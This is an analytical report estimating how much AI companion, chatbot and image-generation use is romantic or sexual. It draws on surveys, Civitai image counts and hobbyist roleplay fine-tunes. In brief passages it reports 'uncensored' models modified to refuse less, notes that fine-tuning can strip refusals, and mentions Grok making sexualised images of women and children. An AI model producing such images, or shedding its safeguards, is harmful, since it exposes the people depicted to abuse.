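Elon's researchers classed 27% of adults online as "AI companion users", but one of the seven qualifying purposes was entertainment, which two thirds of the group had chosen. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 45% of these users described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. Only 9% had used it for romantic chat, which is about 2.4% of adults online (0.27 × 0.09). Another 17% had used it for roleplay, but the option read "roleplaying various scenarios I might face", which fits rehearsing a job interview better than romantic roleplay.

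Verasight's question does not define a companion app, so some people may have counted ChatGPT. The 35% who reported using one consists of 10% who had done so once, 17% several times, and 8% frequently. Even the frequent users are twice as common as the 4% in Pew's survey who ever use a chatbot for companionship. Some frequent users may talk to AI characters for fun and not think of it as companionship. Online polls also include a few careless respondents, whose mistaken answers can double the apparent rate of a rare behaviour.

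The 19% who have chatted with a simulated romantic partner include people who tried it once out of curiosity, while Elon asked only about the past six months. Poll results on romance also depend on single words in the question. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* compared two polls. SurveyMonkey asked about "romantic relationships" with AI and got a surprisingly high figure. The dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute found that 16% of adults had interacted with AI as a romantic companion.

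The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026) is hard to reconcile with the other results. About 15% of the 2,431 Americans it surveyed, all aged 18 to 30 and dating, engaged or married, said they regularly chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. In Elon's data, under 4% of online adults aged 18 to 44 had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. The age ranges differ, but probably not by enough to explain a fourfold gap. The Wheatley survey used an online quota sample, which matches the population on traits such as sex but doesn't choose people at random. The institute, which published the report with the Institute for Family Studies, also regards these interactions as "counterfeit". Its figure could be right, but Elon's seems the safer guide to recent use.

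Together, the surveys suggest that a few percent of American adults have recently used AI for romance, and perhaps one in six have tried it at some point.

### When 20% of people make 1% of messages

Those figures can be right even if only 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations involve games or role play. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 1,000 messages a year, and 200 of them have tried a romantic chat. Of those 200, 190 lost interest after 20 romantic messages each (3,800 in all), while the other ten kept coming back and sent 620 each (6,200 in all). Romance then makes up 10,000 of the million messages, or 1%, although 20% of people have tried it.

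The ten regulars send most of the romantic messages, so the share depends on them. If each sent 10,000 a year instead of 620, and nobody else changed, the share would rise to 9–10%, but a survey would still find that 20% had tried it.

### Teenagers and young adults

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports the best-known figure for teenagers, that 72% have interacted with AI companions at least once. The children's media group surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 52% used companions at least a few times a month. About 13% used them daily, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by California's school boards association (CSBA).

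The survey counted apps such as Character.AI and Replika as companions, as well as ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. It excluded homework helpers. Education Week (2025) reported that Michael Robb, one of the researchers, wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the general chatbots behind them, though he thought the true number was still large.

A Pew survey found much lower use. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The two surveys asked about different things, since a teenager who swaps jokes with a cartoon character counts as a companion user for Common Sense Media but may not fit either of Pew's categories. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between Pew's 16% and Common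 Sense Media's 72%.

Figures on teenage romance with AI need even more care. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which about one in five high school students said that they *or someone they knew* had had a romantic relationship with an AI. If 1% of students had had one, and each student would know if any of 20 friends had, about 19% of students (1 − 0.99²¹) would be expected to say yes. The survey result is therefore compatible with a rate of one in a hundred.

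British surveys also find higher numbers when they ask broad questions than when they ask narrow ones. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, about half of them regularly. One in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions, which is probably the most direct survey figure on sex for any country. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, which covers 2,000 UK adults, reports that a quarter of regular users of language models wanted meaningful conversation from them, but only a small minority used AI characters on companion sites.

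Companionship can also matter to children who don't use companion apps. Internet Matters (2025), a British online safety group, found that 35% of children who use chatbots said using them felt like talking to a friend, and 12% said they used them because they had no one else to talk to.

### How many people use the apps

Character.AI's audience is usually put at 20 million, but writers disagree about what the number counts. Pang and colleagues give it as monthly visits in October 2024, and Kieserman and colleagues as active users. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) gives it as monthly active users in February 2026. Someone who opens the site every day makes about 30 visits a month, so 20 million visits could come from fewer than a million people.

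If 3% of American adults use Character.AI, as Pew's survey suggests, that is about 8 million people before counting teenagers or anyone abroad. Elon's data show a similar share, about 2% of online adults over six months. Some of these people probably use it less than monthly, but the figures fit 20 million monthly users worldwide much better than one million.

Pang and colleagues also report average use of more than an hour a day. Such averages usually cover only the people who opened the app that day, and a few very heavy users can raise them a lot.

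Pang and colleagues report that Replika had more than ten million registered users by 2023. That count includes people who tried the app once and left, so the number using it at any time must be lower, possibly much lower. Kieserman and colleagues say only that Chai, another character app, has millions of users. Pang and colleagues also cite a report of more than 660 million users for Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014 and later spun off. If that figure is cumulative, it shows how many people have tried the chatbot but little about how many treat it as a companion.

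### How much of the use is romantic or sexual

Pang and colleagues report that about 40% of Replika's users described their AI as a romantic partner or spouse. In *Me and My Bot*, about 46% of relationship posts were about romance and under 8% were mainly about sex. The romance figure is the closer comparison, because a person can call a chatbot a wife and rarely write about sex.

Neither figure is a good measure of what happens in the chats. *Me and My Bot* probably understates sex, partly because its author, Richard Fabes, found the posts by searching for 21 phrases such as "soulmate", "bond with" and "can't live without", none of them sexual. He also left out the official forum of Janitor AI, a character site popular with roleplayers, because official forums are mostly announcements and support threads. Erotic scenes between invented characters could have gone under storytelling, a separate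 category with 364 posts about users' own bots.

People also choose what to make public. Azam and colleagues chose Reddit for their study of privacy because relationships with AI are still stigmatised and the site lets people post under pseudonyms. Someone using a pseudonym may admit to loving a chatbot but still not describe their sexual tastes, particularly if friends know the account. People also have little reason to post about a scene that went well.

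In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) started with 1.38 million posts from 60 forums and kept the 3,383 in which the writer clearly disclosed a romance with an AI. Between 2017 and 2025, these posts shifted from happy intimacy towards technical problems, platform rules and effects on people's lives. This does not show that the relationships became less intimate, because people have much more reason to post when an app breaks or changes its rules. An update can fill a forum with complaints while private conversations go on much as before.

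Replika's 40% has a different weakness, which is that it's unclear which users it covers. Pang and colleagues apply it to all registered users, which would mean four million people in love. If it covered only active users, and there were a million of them, the number would be 400,000, or 4% of registered users. The figure might also come from a survey that devoted users were more likely to answer, or from a relationship label that people chose in the app. A company has reason to choose a count that makes its users look more attached when it talks to investors, and one that makes them look less attached when it talks to regulators. The figure also dates from around 2023, the year Replika removed and then partly restored erotic roleplay, so it may not describe the app today.

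Actual chats are better evidence. In the Stanford study *The Rise of AI Companions*, 237 of the 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed donated 4,664 chat sessions of about 100 messages each. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68% of the sessions, although only 12% of the people surveyed described their relationship with a chatbot in romantic terms. Even among donors who said they mainly wanted entertainment, 79% had at least one conversation with romantic exploration.

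The 68% is probably too high as a measure of how much romance the chats contain. A session counted if the theme came up at all, so a single kiss in a hundred messages of adventure could qualify. One caption also describes the sessions as those related to companionship, which could mean that the researchers had already excluded others. On the other hand, only a fifth of the sample donated chats, and people with embarrassing ones may have declined, which would lower the figure. Romance is clearly common on Character.AI, but the study can't show how much of it is explicit because the category combines romance with sex.

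Someone who likes stories about falling in love with a vampire can truthfully give "entertainment" as a main purpose. A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), still asked people for their primary use but also had them rate companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately.

### Wanting more and wanting less

Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 descriptions that people had written for Character.AI chatbots, some from the most popular chatbots and some chosen at random. The intimate ones had plots like those of romantic fiction. They typically offered a young, masculine character with power over the user, who might play the character's assistant, and many included violence. Other descriptions offered open-ended fantasy worlds. Kieserman and colleagues argue that romantic fiction and fantasy describe how people use the platform better than the usual idea of lonely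 people seeking company.

In the 2,078 Reddit posts, some users complained that a chatbot had pushed a scene towards sex or violence when they had not wanted it, while many others complained that it gave them too little sexual content. Users disagreed about whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting was to blame for unwanted replies.

The posts can't show which group is larger, because satisfied users seldom post, but they do show that a company can't please everyone by making all its characters more explicit or less explicit. The same person might want a slow romance one night and an explicit scene the next, so users may be complaining less about the amount of sex than about who decides when it happens.

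Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had each had a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Some began because they lacked support from other people or were under pressure in daily life, some wanted to explore fantasies, and some followed recommendations on social media. Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so a count of companion app users would have missed them. Chen and Hiniker recruited mostly through online communities for AI companions, so the sample is useful for learning people's reasons but not for estimating proportions. Participants said the relationships had improved their well-being and taught them social skills. They also said the attachment felt like a drug they couldn't quit and left them less interested in dating people.

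## How much AI image making is sexual

Almost all the evidence on sexual AI images, including the best available counts, comes from Civitai, the largest site for sharing open image models. Civitai rates how explicit each posted image is and lets researchers collect the ratings. This evidence is based on numbers of images rather than people, unlike surveys of companion apps. No company that runs a closed image generator publishes the sexual share of what its users make.

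### Civitai and the people who post there

Civitai started in 2022 and works like a social network for AI image making. Members upload models and adapters for others to download, and post pictures they make with the site's generator or on their own computers. Other members can comment, react, and tip in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per thousand. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors by November 2024. Its investors include Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that co-wrote the OpenRouter study.

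Few of those visitors post images. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public records up to 15 December 2023 and found 52,546 people who had posted images. Civitai had about 10 million visitors that November, so even if all of them were still active, the people who had posted images were only about one in 200 visitors.

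Among people who had posted at least three images, 95% had posted at least one with a tag that Wei and colleagues classed as NSFW, and 30% had posted only such images. But more than 58% of model makers with at least three models had made none that were NSFW or imitated a real person. Most of them specialised in fictional characters, which other people could use for any kind of picture.

### From 41% to 80%

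The largest count, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), covers 40.6 million images posted between November 2022 and December 2024. The NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

The share rose unevenly. It had already reached 51% by February 2023 and stayed near 50% until the autumn. It then rose from 56% in December 2023 to 80% in June 2024 and hardly moved for the rest of the year. January 2023 is a weak starting point because people posted only about 27,000 images that month, compared with 5.5 million in December 2024.

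Between February and June 2024, monthly NSFW posts quadrupled from about 570,000 to 2.4 million. Other posts also grew, by 70%, from about 360,000 to 610,000. New members may have come for sexual images, or existing members may have started posting more of them.

Stricter rating software could also have raised the share, even if people were posting the same pictures as before. Civitai rates images using Amazon's image recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers. Wagner and Cetinic add that such classifiers wrongly label images of women as explicit more often than images of men. They found roughly six female figures for every male one in a sample of about 40,000 images, so this error probably makes the share too high, though nobody knows by how much.

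An earlier study, *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024), found that the NSFW share of 6.5 million posted images rose from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. It is not independent evidence of the trend, because the two studies share two authors and use the same ratings from the same site. Their image totals for December 2023 to March 2024 are identical.

### Where "NSFW" begins

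Civitai's ratings resemble those for films. PG content is safe for anyone. PG-13 covers revealing clothes, violence and light gore. R covers partial nudity, adult themes and graphic violence, and X covers graphic nudity. XXX covers overtly sexual or disturbing graphic content.

Civitai might rate a picture of a woman in a bikini on a beach PG-13 for revealing clothes. Wagner and Cetinic would count it as NSFW because they include everything above PG, but Ghosh and colleagues would not because they start at R. Wei and colleagues used tags, so they would count the picture if it were tagged "sexy attire". Their separate check of prompt text would probably not flag "a woman in a bikini on a beach".

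If someone posts nine landscapes and one picture of a woman that is NSFW by the PG-13 threshold but not by the R threshold, 10% of the pictures are NSFW by the first threshold and 0% by the second. If the woman is topless, the share is 10% by both.

| Study | What it counts | What makes it NSFW | NSFW share | Does the bikini picture count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cetinic | 40.6 million posted images | Rated PG-13 or higher | 41% rising to 80% | Yes |
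| De Rosa Palmini and colleagues | 6.5 million posted images | Probably rated PG-13 or higher | 55% rising to 73% | Probably |
| Wei and colleagues, tags | 2.7 million posted images | Tags such as "nudity" or "sexy attire" | 72% | If tagged |
| Wei and colleagues, prompts | 1.5 million prompts | Flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 27% | Probably not |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 paid requests | An example image rated R or higher | 43% | No |

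De Rosa Palmini and colleagues write in *Civiverse* that they counted images rated "above PG13", which would exclude bikini images. But their monthly shares are the same as those of Wagner and Cetinic, who state in their notes that they counted every rating above PG. *Civiverse* therefore probably used the same threshold and misstated it.

The share of AI images counted as NSFW depends heavily on the test. The two larger collections cover nearly the same pictures up to December 2023. By Wei and colleagues' tags, 72% of these are NSFW, while combining Wagner and Cetinic's monthly figures gives about 53%. Only 27% of the published prompts were explicit enough for OpenAI's tool to flag.

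Because the monthly figures don't separate PG-13 images from those with higher ratings, the 80% is an upper limit on the share of posted images that show nudity or sex, not counting any that Civitai rated too mildly. The true share could be far lower, and some images rated R or XXX will be violent and not sexual.

### What people pay for

Civitai also lets members post paid requests, which it calls bounties. A member describes what they want, attaches example images and offers Buzz, and other members compete to make it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for an adapter, which the requester could use to make any number of pictures, and 30% asked for images.

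The researchers gave each request the rating of its most explicit example. They found that 43% were NSFW and 17% had an example rated XXX. When they also counted requests with mild examples but text that asked for NSFW material, the total rose to 48%. The weekly share passed 50% in September 2024.

Classifying each request by its most explicit example raises the NSFW share, since one R-rated picture among ten makes the whole request NSFW. Ghosh and colleagues reason that a single explicit example shows the requester is open to explicit results. That is sensible for judging what a request allows, but it makes the 43% hard to compare with shares of individual images.

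The researchers also ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the example images. It flagged sexual content in 1,092 of the 4,704 requests that had images, or 23%. For roughly the same set of requests, the sexual share is therefore 43% using an R rating as the test, 23% using OpenAI's tool and 17% using an XXX rating. OpenAI's tool and Civitai's ratings agreed on 77% of requests, and on 84% when R was treated as safe. Much of the disagreement was therefore about R-rated pictures.

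The most active fifth of requesters made about half of all requests. The share was 49% for NSFW requests and 53% for the rest. The requests were far less concentrated among a few people than the fiction in WildChat was, so a handful of very active requesters can't explain why so many requests were sexual.

The payments were small, averaging $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others. NSFW requests paid about $13,800 in total, not counting what some requesters paid outside the official system. The bounties show what a few thousand requests were for, but they don't measure how much money sexual images earn.

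### Why Civitai is not typical of AI images

Posted images are a small and unrepresentative part of what people generate, and De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that Civitai's data include only those that someone chose to share. DiffusionDB, a collection described in *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024), gives an idea of the difference. It holds 14 million images that people made in 12 days of August 2022 on the Discord chat server for Stable Diffusion, an open image model. That is about 1.2 million a day, more than six times as many as Civitai's members posted daily in December 2024, when posting peaked.

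The sexual share of posted images can be higher or lower than the share of all images made. Wei and colleagues found that NSFW images on Civitai earned 63% more favourites and 53% more in tips than other images, which gives members a reason to share them. But people embarrassed by their tastes may make hundreds of pictures and post none.

Civitai also attracts people whom other services turn away. Suppose 1,000 people make AI images, and 40 of them want sexual ones. Closed tools refuse to make these, so all 40 post on Civitai, along with ten of the other 960. If everyone on the site posts the same number of images, 80% of Civitai's images are sexual, although only 4% of the 1,000 people wanted any. So the site's 80% could come from a small minority of image makers or a large one.

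Because closed tools refuse sexual requests, a company that counted only the images its tool produced would miss most of the demand for sexual images, as with sexual roleplay on Claude.

### Older evidence from general tools

Prompts on Civitai scored far higher on OpenAI's moderation tool than prompts from general image tools. Wei and colleagues compared Civitai's prompts with about 1.5 million from the Stable Diffusion server and a similar number from Midjourney, a closed image generator. On the tool's scale of 0 to 1, the average score was 0.286 on Civitai, 0.007 on Midjourney and 0.005 on the Stable Diffusion server.

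These averages limit how many prompts could have been explicit. The tool flags a prompt when its score is above 0.53. If a share *p* of the prompts scored above 0.53, the average is at least 0.53 × *p*, even if all the others scored zero. For Midjourney, *p* can be at most 0.007 / 0.53, or about 1.3%. For the Stable Diffusion server, the limit is about 0.9%. Civitai's 27% is at least 20 times either limit.

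The gap probably comes from the venue, its rules and its users. The underlying model doesn't explain it, because most of the popular models on Civitai were themselves versions of Stable Diffusion. Members of a chat server could also see one another's requests. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since the Stable Diffusion prompts date from the month the model was released.

Images give a less clear answer than prompts. Zheng and colleagues collected 6.8 million images from the art site Artbreeder and compared their scores from an automatic NSFW detector with those of other collections. They concluded that both their own collection and DiffusionDB, the source of the very mild prompts, contained a substantial amount of potentially NSFW material. They published the distribution of scores but no percentages.

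The image detector may be too sensitive, or models may draw nudity that nobody requested. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most-downloaded full models on Civitai the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". In the resulting images, the women were mostly nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. With such models, the share of images that are sexual could be much higher than the share of requests that are, and only the requests are good evidence of what people wanted.

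Recent outside counts for mainstream tools are rare. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Elon Musk's Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. This was after the launch of a one-click editing feature, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Civitai since the counts ended

All the Civitai counts stop by January 2025, and the site has changed a great deal since. It banned content depicting real people in May 2025. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that the site split in April 2026 into civitai.com, for safe-for-work material, and civitai.red, for mature content.

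Both sites were still running in November 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows that a model can have a separate title, description and cover on each site, while its files, downloads and reviews are shared. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. Repeating the 2024 count on civitai.com alone would probably show the NSFW share falling close to zero, even if people were making the same pictures. A fair comparison would have to combine the two sites.

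Some of the activity may also have moved to places where nobody rates the images. The rival site Tensor.Art announced "temporary" limits on pornographic models and posts, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Models that a site deletes can remain available elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan users who make fake nudes, traced nearly all the NSFW models they shared to one archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had been deleted at least once from their original site, usually Civitai or Hugging Face, but people could still download them.

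## Language models fine-tuned for roleplay

A roleplay fine-tune is a general language model trained further on conversations with characters. Since early 2023, hobbyists have made many of these and given them away, often for use in adult scenes. Companies now train models for the same purpose, which shows some of the hobby's influence. It is less clear whether the hobby contributed anything new to language models in general. The best candidates are two techniques that spread through hobbyist forums, one for longer memory and one for choosing words.

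### How people make one

A maker starts with a base model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and a collection of dialogues, each with a description of a character. During training, the model predicts the character's next line token by token, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual line more likely. After thousands of examples, the model tends to answer in the voice of whatever character a user describes. Many makers train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the base model.

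*RoleLLM* (2023) describes an academic example of fine-tuning for roleplay. The researchers trained an adapter for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on two sets of examples, one of characters answering ordinary requests in their own style and one of characters answering questions about their own lives and stories. GPT-4, prompted to play the characters, wrote part of the data, so the open model learned to roleplay partly from a closed model's output.

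Makers also merge fine-tuned models. The simplest method averages their weights, so a weight of 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25 in an even blend. This generally works only when both models come from the same base, because otherwise weights in the same position serve different functions in the two models. Merging needs no training, so a hobbyist can try many blends and keep the one that writes best.

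Roleplayers want a model that stays in character, remembers the story, varies its prose and refuses less. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove a base model's refusals, whether or not its maker cares about roleplay.

*Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* covers the other three wishes from the perspective of MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer that runs the character apps Talkie and Xingye. The company reports that users ask for a new version of a reply mostly at turning points, such as a confession of love. It looks for faults such as characters who swap voices, forget who is related to whom, repeat themselves or speak for the user. Users can also become attached to a model's faults. When MiniMax switched long-term users to a model it considered better, some complained on social media or went back to the old one because their character no longer sounded right.

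### From Pygmalion to DeepSeek

Pygmalion, one of the first hobby projects of this kind, appeared in early 2023. *SHARP* (2024), a study of how roleplay models get facts wrong, still counted it among five popular open models for roleplay and tested a version built on Llama 2. In the summer of 2023, a hobbyist called Gryphe released MythoMax, a 13-billion-weight model made by merging Llama 2 fine-tunes. Later hobby models were made the same way from newer base models by Mistral, Meta and Alibaba.

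By 2025, most roleplay on open-weight models had probably moved to general models that no hobbyist had altered. Aubakirova and colleagues list the ten open-weight developers with the most traffic on OpenRouter, and none is a hobby roleplay project. DeepSeek ranks first, with 14.37 trillion tokens in 13 months, and Google ranks tenth, with 0.82 trillion. No single hobbyist can have had more than Google, whose total is less than 5% of the roughly 17.6 trillion tokens estimated earlier for open-weight roleplay. Many small developers could add up to more, and nobody counts the people who run hobbyist models on home computers, which can hold a 13-billion-weight model but not DeepSeek's.

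Besides DeepSeek's low price, one likely reason is the size of its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights. A model that large can usually stay in character from a written description alone.

### How many there are

The large studies that count models on Hugging Face do not count roleplay models separately. The closest substitute is a count of "uncensored" models, which their makers have deliberately modified to refuse fewer requests.

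*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers, and 547 merges. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on the site at the end of February 2026. The 12,182 uncensored models, including the copies and merges, made up about 0.5% of that total.

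*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, reports a much higher share of uncensored models, about 1.6% (11,598 of just over 700,000). The number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The two studies used different search methods and start dates, and the older count is hard to reconcile with the newer one unless the earlier study used a looser definition. Only 16.5% of the models in the earlier study carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, so counting by that label would miss most of them.

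Neither figure measures roleplay well, because a roleplay model can still refuse requests and people also want uncensored models for other things. 10a Labs classed 37% of 1,643 GitHub applications that used uncensored models as general chatbots, 16% as cybersecurity tools and 16% as document processing. Sexual roleplay, sexual storytelling and all other uses made up at most 31%. Sexual roleplay and storytelling could make up a larger share of actual use, because someone who chats with a downloaded model through SillyTavern has no reason to publish an application.

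### SuperHOT and longer memory

The first Llama models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, including the character's description, and a long roleplay soon exceeded that limit. A Runpod post, *SuperHot 8k Token Context Models Are Here For Text Generation*, describes how jarring it was, for someone used to human writing partners, that a model forgot critical details so easily.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta found that simply training on longer texts, for more than 10,000 batches, raised the usable context length only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

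The obstacle is how Llama represents word order. The model rotates the numbers that stand for each token by angles proportional to the token's position, so the difference between two tokens' angles shows how far apart they are. Llama's training includes no distances above 2,048 tokens, and beyond that the scores that determine how much one token affects another can become enormous.

The solution is to squeeze the positions into the familiar range. If a model trained on *L* tokens has to handle *L′*, the software replaces each position *m* with

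*m* × *L* / *L′*.

For 8,192 tokens the factor is 2,048 / 8,192, or one quarter, so the 6,000th token gets position 1,500 and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. Fractional positions were not in the model's original training, but they lie between positions that were, and the model needs only a little more training to adjust.

Chen and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among for each next token, so lower is better. On a collection of books, the smallest Llama scored 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of text and over 1,000 with 4,096. After squeezing and 1,000 training steps, it scored 6.95 with 8,192 tokens, so it was using the extra text. The team extended the limit as far as 32,768 tokens.

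A hobbyist known as kaiokendev had the same idea while making SuperHOT, an adult roleplay model, and described it in a blog post. Chen and colleagues learned of the post just before releasing their paper and credited it as concurrent work that had extended the limit from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

SuperHOT's adapter then spread well beyond roleplay. Runpod lists long-memory versions of at least seven model families, including general chatbots such as Vicuna and Koala. In *Thanks for all the hard work! Chance to see superhot-65b?*, the user Panchovix asked for a larger version. SuperHOT's maker replied that many people were merging the adapter, and joked that it was not "Blank-Slate-8K". People who wanted only the longer memory also got some of the roleplay training.

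Lawyers and programmers would have wanted longer memory anyway, and the dates suggest it would have come at nearly the same time. Meta's researchers had finished their own version before they heard of SuperHOT, and they cited the need for longer memory in long conversations, summaries of long documents and long-term planning. Without the hobbyist, the squeezing method would have reached home users perhaps a few weeks later.

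EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, credits both kaiokendev and Meta with the original method of squeezing rotations, and traces three later refinements to public posts. Squeezing every rotation equally blurs the fast ones, which help the model tell nearby tokens apart. A Reddit post proposed squeezing the fast rotations less than the slow ones, and a GitHub contribution refined that idea. Another Reddit post proposed increasing the squeeze as the text grows, so that short conversations lose nothing. EleutherAI's post describes YaRN, which combines the GitHub idea with a further adjustment and has extended one small Mistral model's context to 128,000 tokens.

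SuperHOT may have sped up these steps by giving hobbyists a working example to improve. But EleutherAI does not say why the people who posted them wanted long memory, and forums for home users of language models include many programmers, who may have wanted it for other uses. Roleplay contributed to this technique, but probably too little to have shaped it.

### Min-p and varied prose

The second candidate is how a model chooses each word. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software called a sampler picks one. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes the prose less predictable, but high temperatures also let in nonsense. At temperature 3, the software takes the cube root of each probability and rescales the results, so a word that was 76 times less likely than the most likely word becomes only about four times less likely.

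A common remedy, top-p, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%, and drops the rest. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p, which works in four steps:

1. Find the probability of the likeliest token.
2. Multiply it by a fixed fraction, such as 0.1, to get a cutoff.
3. Drop every token below the cutoff.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and pick at random.

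One example from Nguyen and colleagues is a sentence about rainbows that should end in "light". At temperature 3, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, so the cutoff is a tenth of that, 3.44%. "Sunlight", at 8.1%, is kept, while "water", at 3.4%, is excluded, though top-p would have kept it. In a fight scene, where the most likely next word has a probability of only 11.9%, the cutoff falls to about 1.2% and many more words are kept. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to fantasy roleplay, where a player wants variety when the model invents a character's name and accuracy when the name comes up again.

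Andrew Baker came up with min-p and shared it with hobbyists. The paper's acknowledgements describe a passion project to see whether small open models could write diverse and interesting stories. Several widely used programs now offer min-p, including Hugging Face's Transformers library and two that roleplayers favour, SillyTavern and KoboldCpp.

It is doubtful that min-p improves the writing. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the original paper by Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of the scores from human raters. Only one of their 12 comparisons between min-p and other samplers still favoured min-p after they corrected for the number of tests. On a set of school maths problems, min-p generally did no better than the other samplers when all had the same amount of tuning. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew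 their claim that some 50,000 repositories had adopted min-p, because their search had produced many false positives.

The human ratings suggest that min-p mostly helps at high temperatures, which users can avoid. At temperature 3, people rated stories made with min-p 7.6 out of 10 for quality, against 6.8 for stories made without a cutoff. But stories made without a cutoff at temperature 1 got 8.0. Hobbyists may still like min-p for reasons the raters could not test, since the raters read short samples and a roleplayer reads hundreds of replies from the same model.

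Min-p's cutoff, which is proportional to the highest probability, was not entirely new either. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a 2023 method called contrastive decoding already used such a cutoff as one part of a more complicated procedure. Min-p would probably not have become a standard option when it did without hobbyists who wanted better stories. It is therefore a better example than SuperHOT of companionship and erotic uses shaping generative AI, but a minor one, and it owes as much to people who write fiction as to anyone seeking romance or sex.

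### How developers responded

MiniMax released M2-her, a model built for roleplay, on 23 January 2026. According to *MiniMax M2-her* (2026), a price listing, the model costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

MiniMax made much of the training data by having one model play a character and another play the user, both working from a library of more than a million character and user descriptions. A planning program steers the plot, a scoring model picks the best of several replies, and every few turns another model rewrites the scene to fix errors. MiniMax then trains the model further on the preferences of its data specialists.

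Users' tastes directly influenced this process, and MiniMax partly corrected for them. At one point the descriptions contained so many "Domineering CEOs" that the company expected the model to become generally aggressive, so it began sampling personalities and relationships evenly. Kieserman and colleagues saw similar tastes in the powerful, masculine characters common on Character.AI.

M2-her is the clearest example of demand for companionship shaping a roleplay model. MiniMax says the model came out of three years of work on its character apps, and that long-term use depends on a stable emotional connection. The company would have had little reason to build M2-her without demand for companionship.

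DeepSeek's response to demand for roleplay is less obvious but may matter more because it concerns a general model. Tabbit's *DeepSeek V4 — 20260424 Version Roleplay* (2026) reposts a guide by Deli Chen, a DeepSeek employee. The guide gives two instructions that change how DeepSeek V4 reasons before it replies in a roleplay. One makes the model reason in the character's voice, and the other makes it plan the scene from outside. The guide advises placing the instruction at the end of the user's first message because that is where it appeared during training.

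That detail is evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 with roleplay in mind. Aubakirova and colleagues claim that developers tailored open models to roleplay, but they offer no evidence of this kind. The detail does not show that romance was the aim, since a player in a fantasy adventure also benefits from a character with an inner life.

Researchers responded with benchmarks such as RoleBench, which the *RoleLLM* team built and which covers 100 characters with about 168,000 samples. It tests whether a model answers correctly, knows what the character knows and speaks in the character's style, scoring replies by how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), a study of the safety risks of roleplay training, trained models to play ten of the characters and tested them on RoleBench.

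Word overlap is a poor measure of how well a model plays a character, because two good replies may share no words. MiniMax gives the example of a character who hides affection behind rudeness and is asked "Do you like me?" Both "Hmph, as if!" and "You're so annoying" are good answers. MiniMax's Role-Play Bench therefore counts mistakes, such as a plain declaration of love from that character, over conversations of 100 turns. M2-her came first overall. This is weak evidence because MiniMax made both the model and the benchmark, although it also reported that M2-her came only fifth for storytelling.

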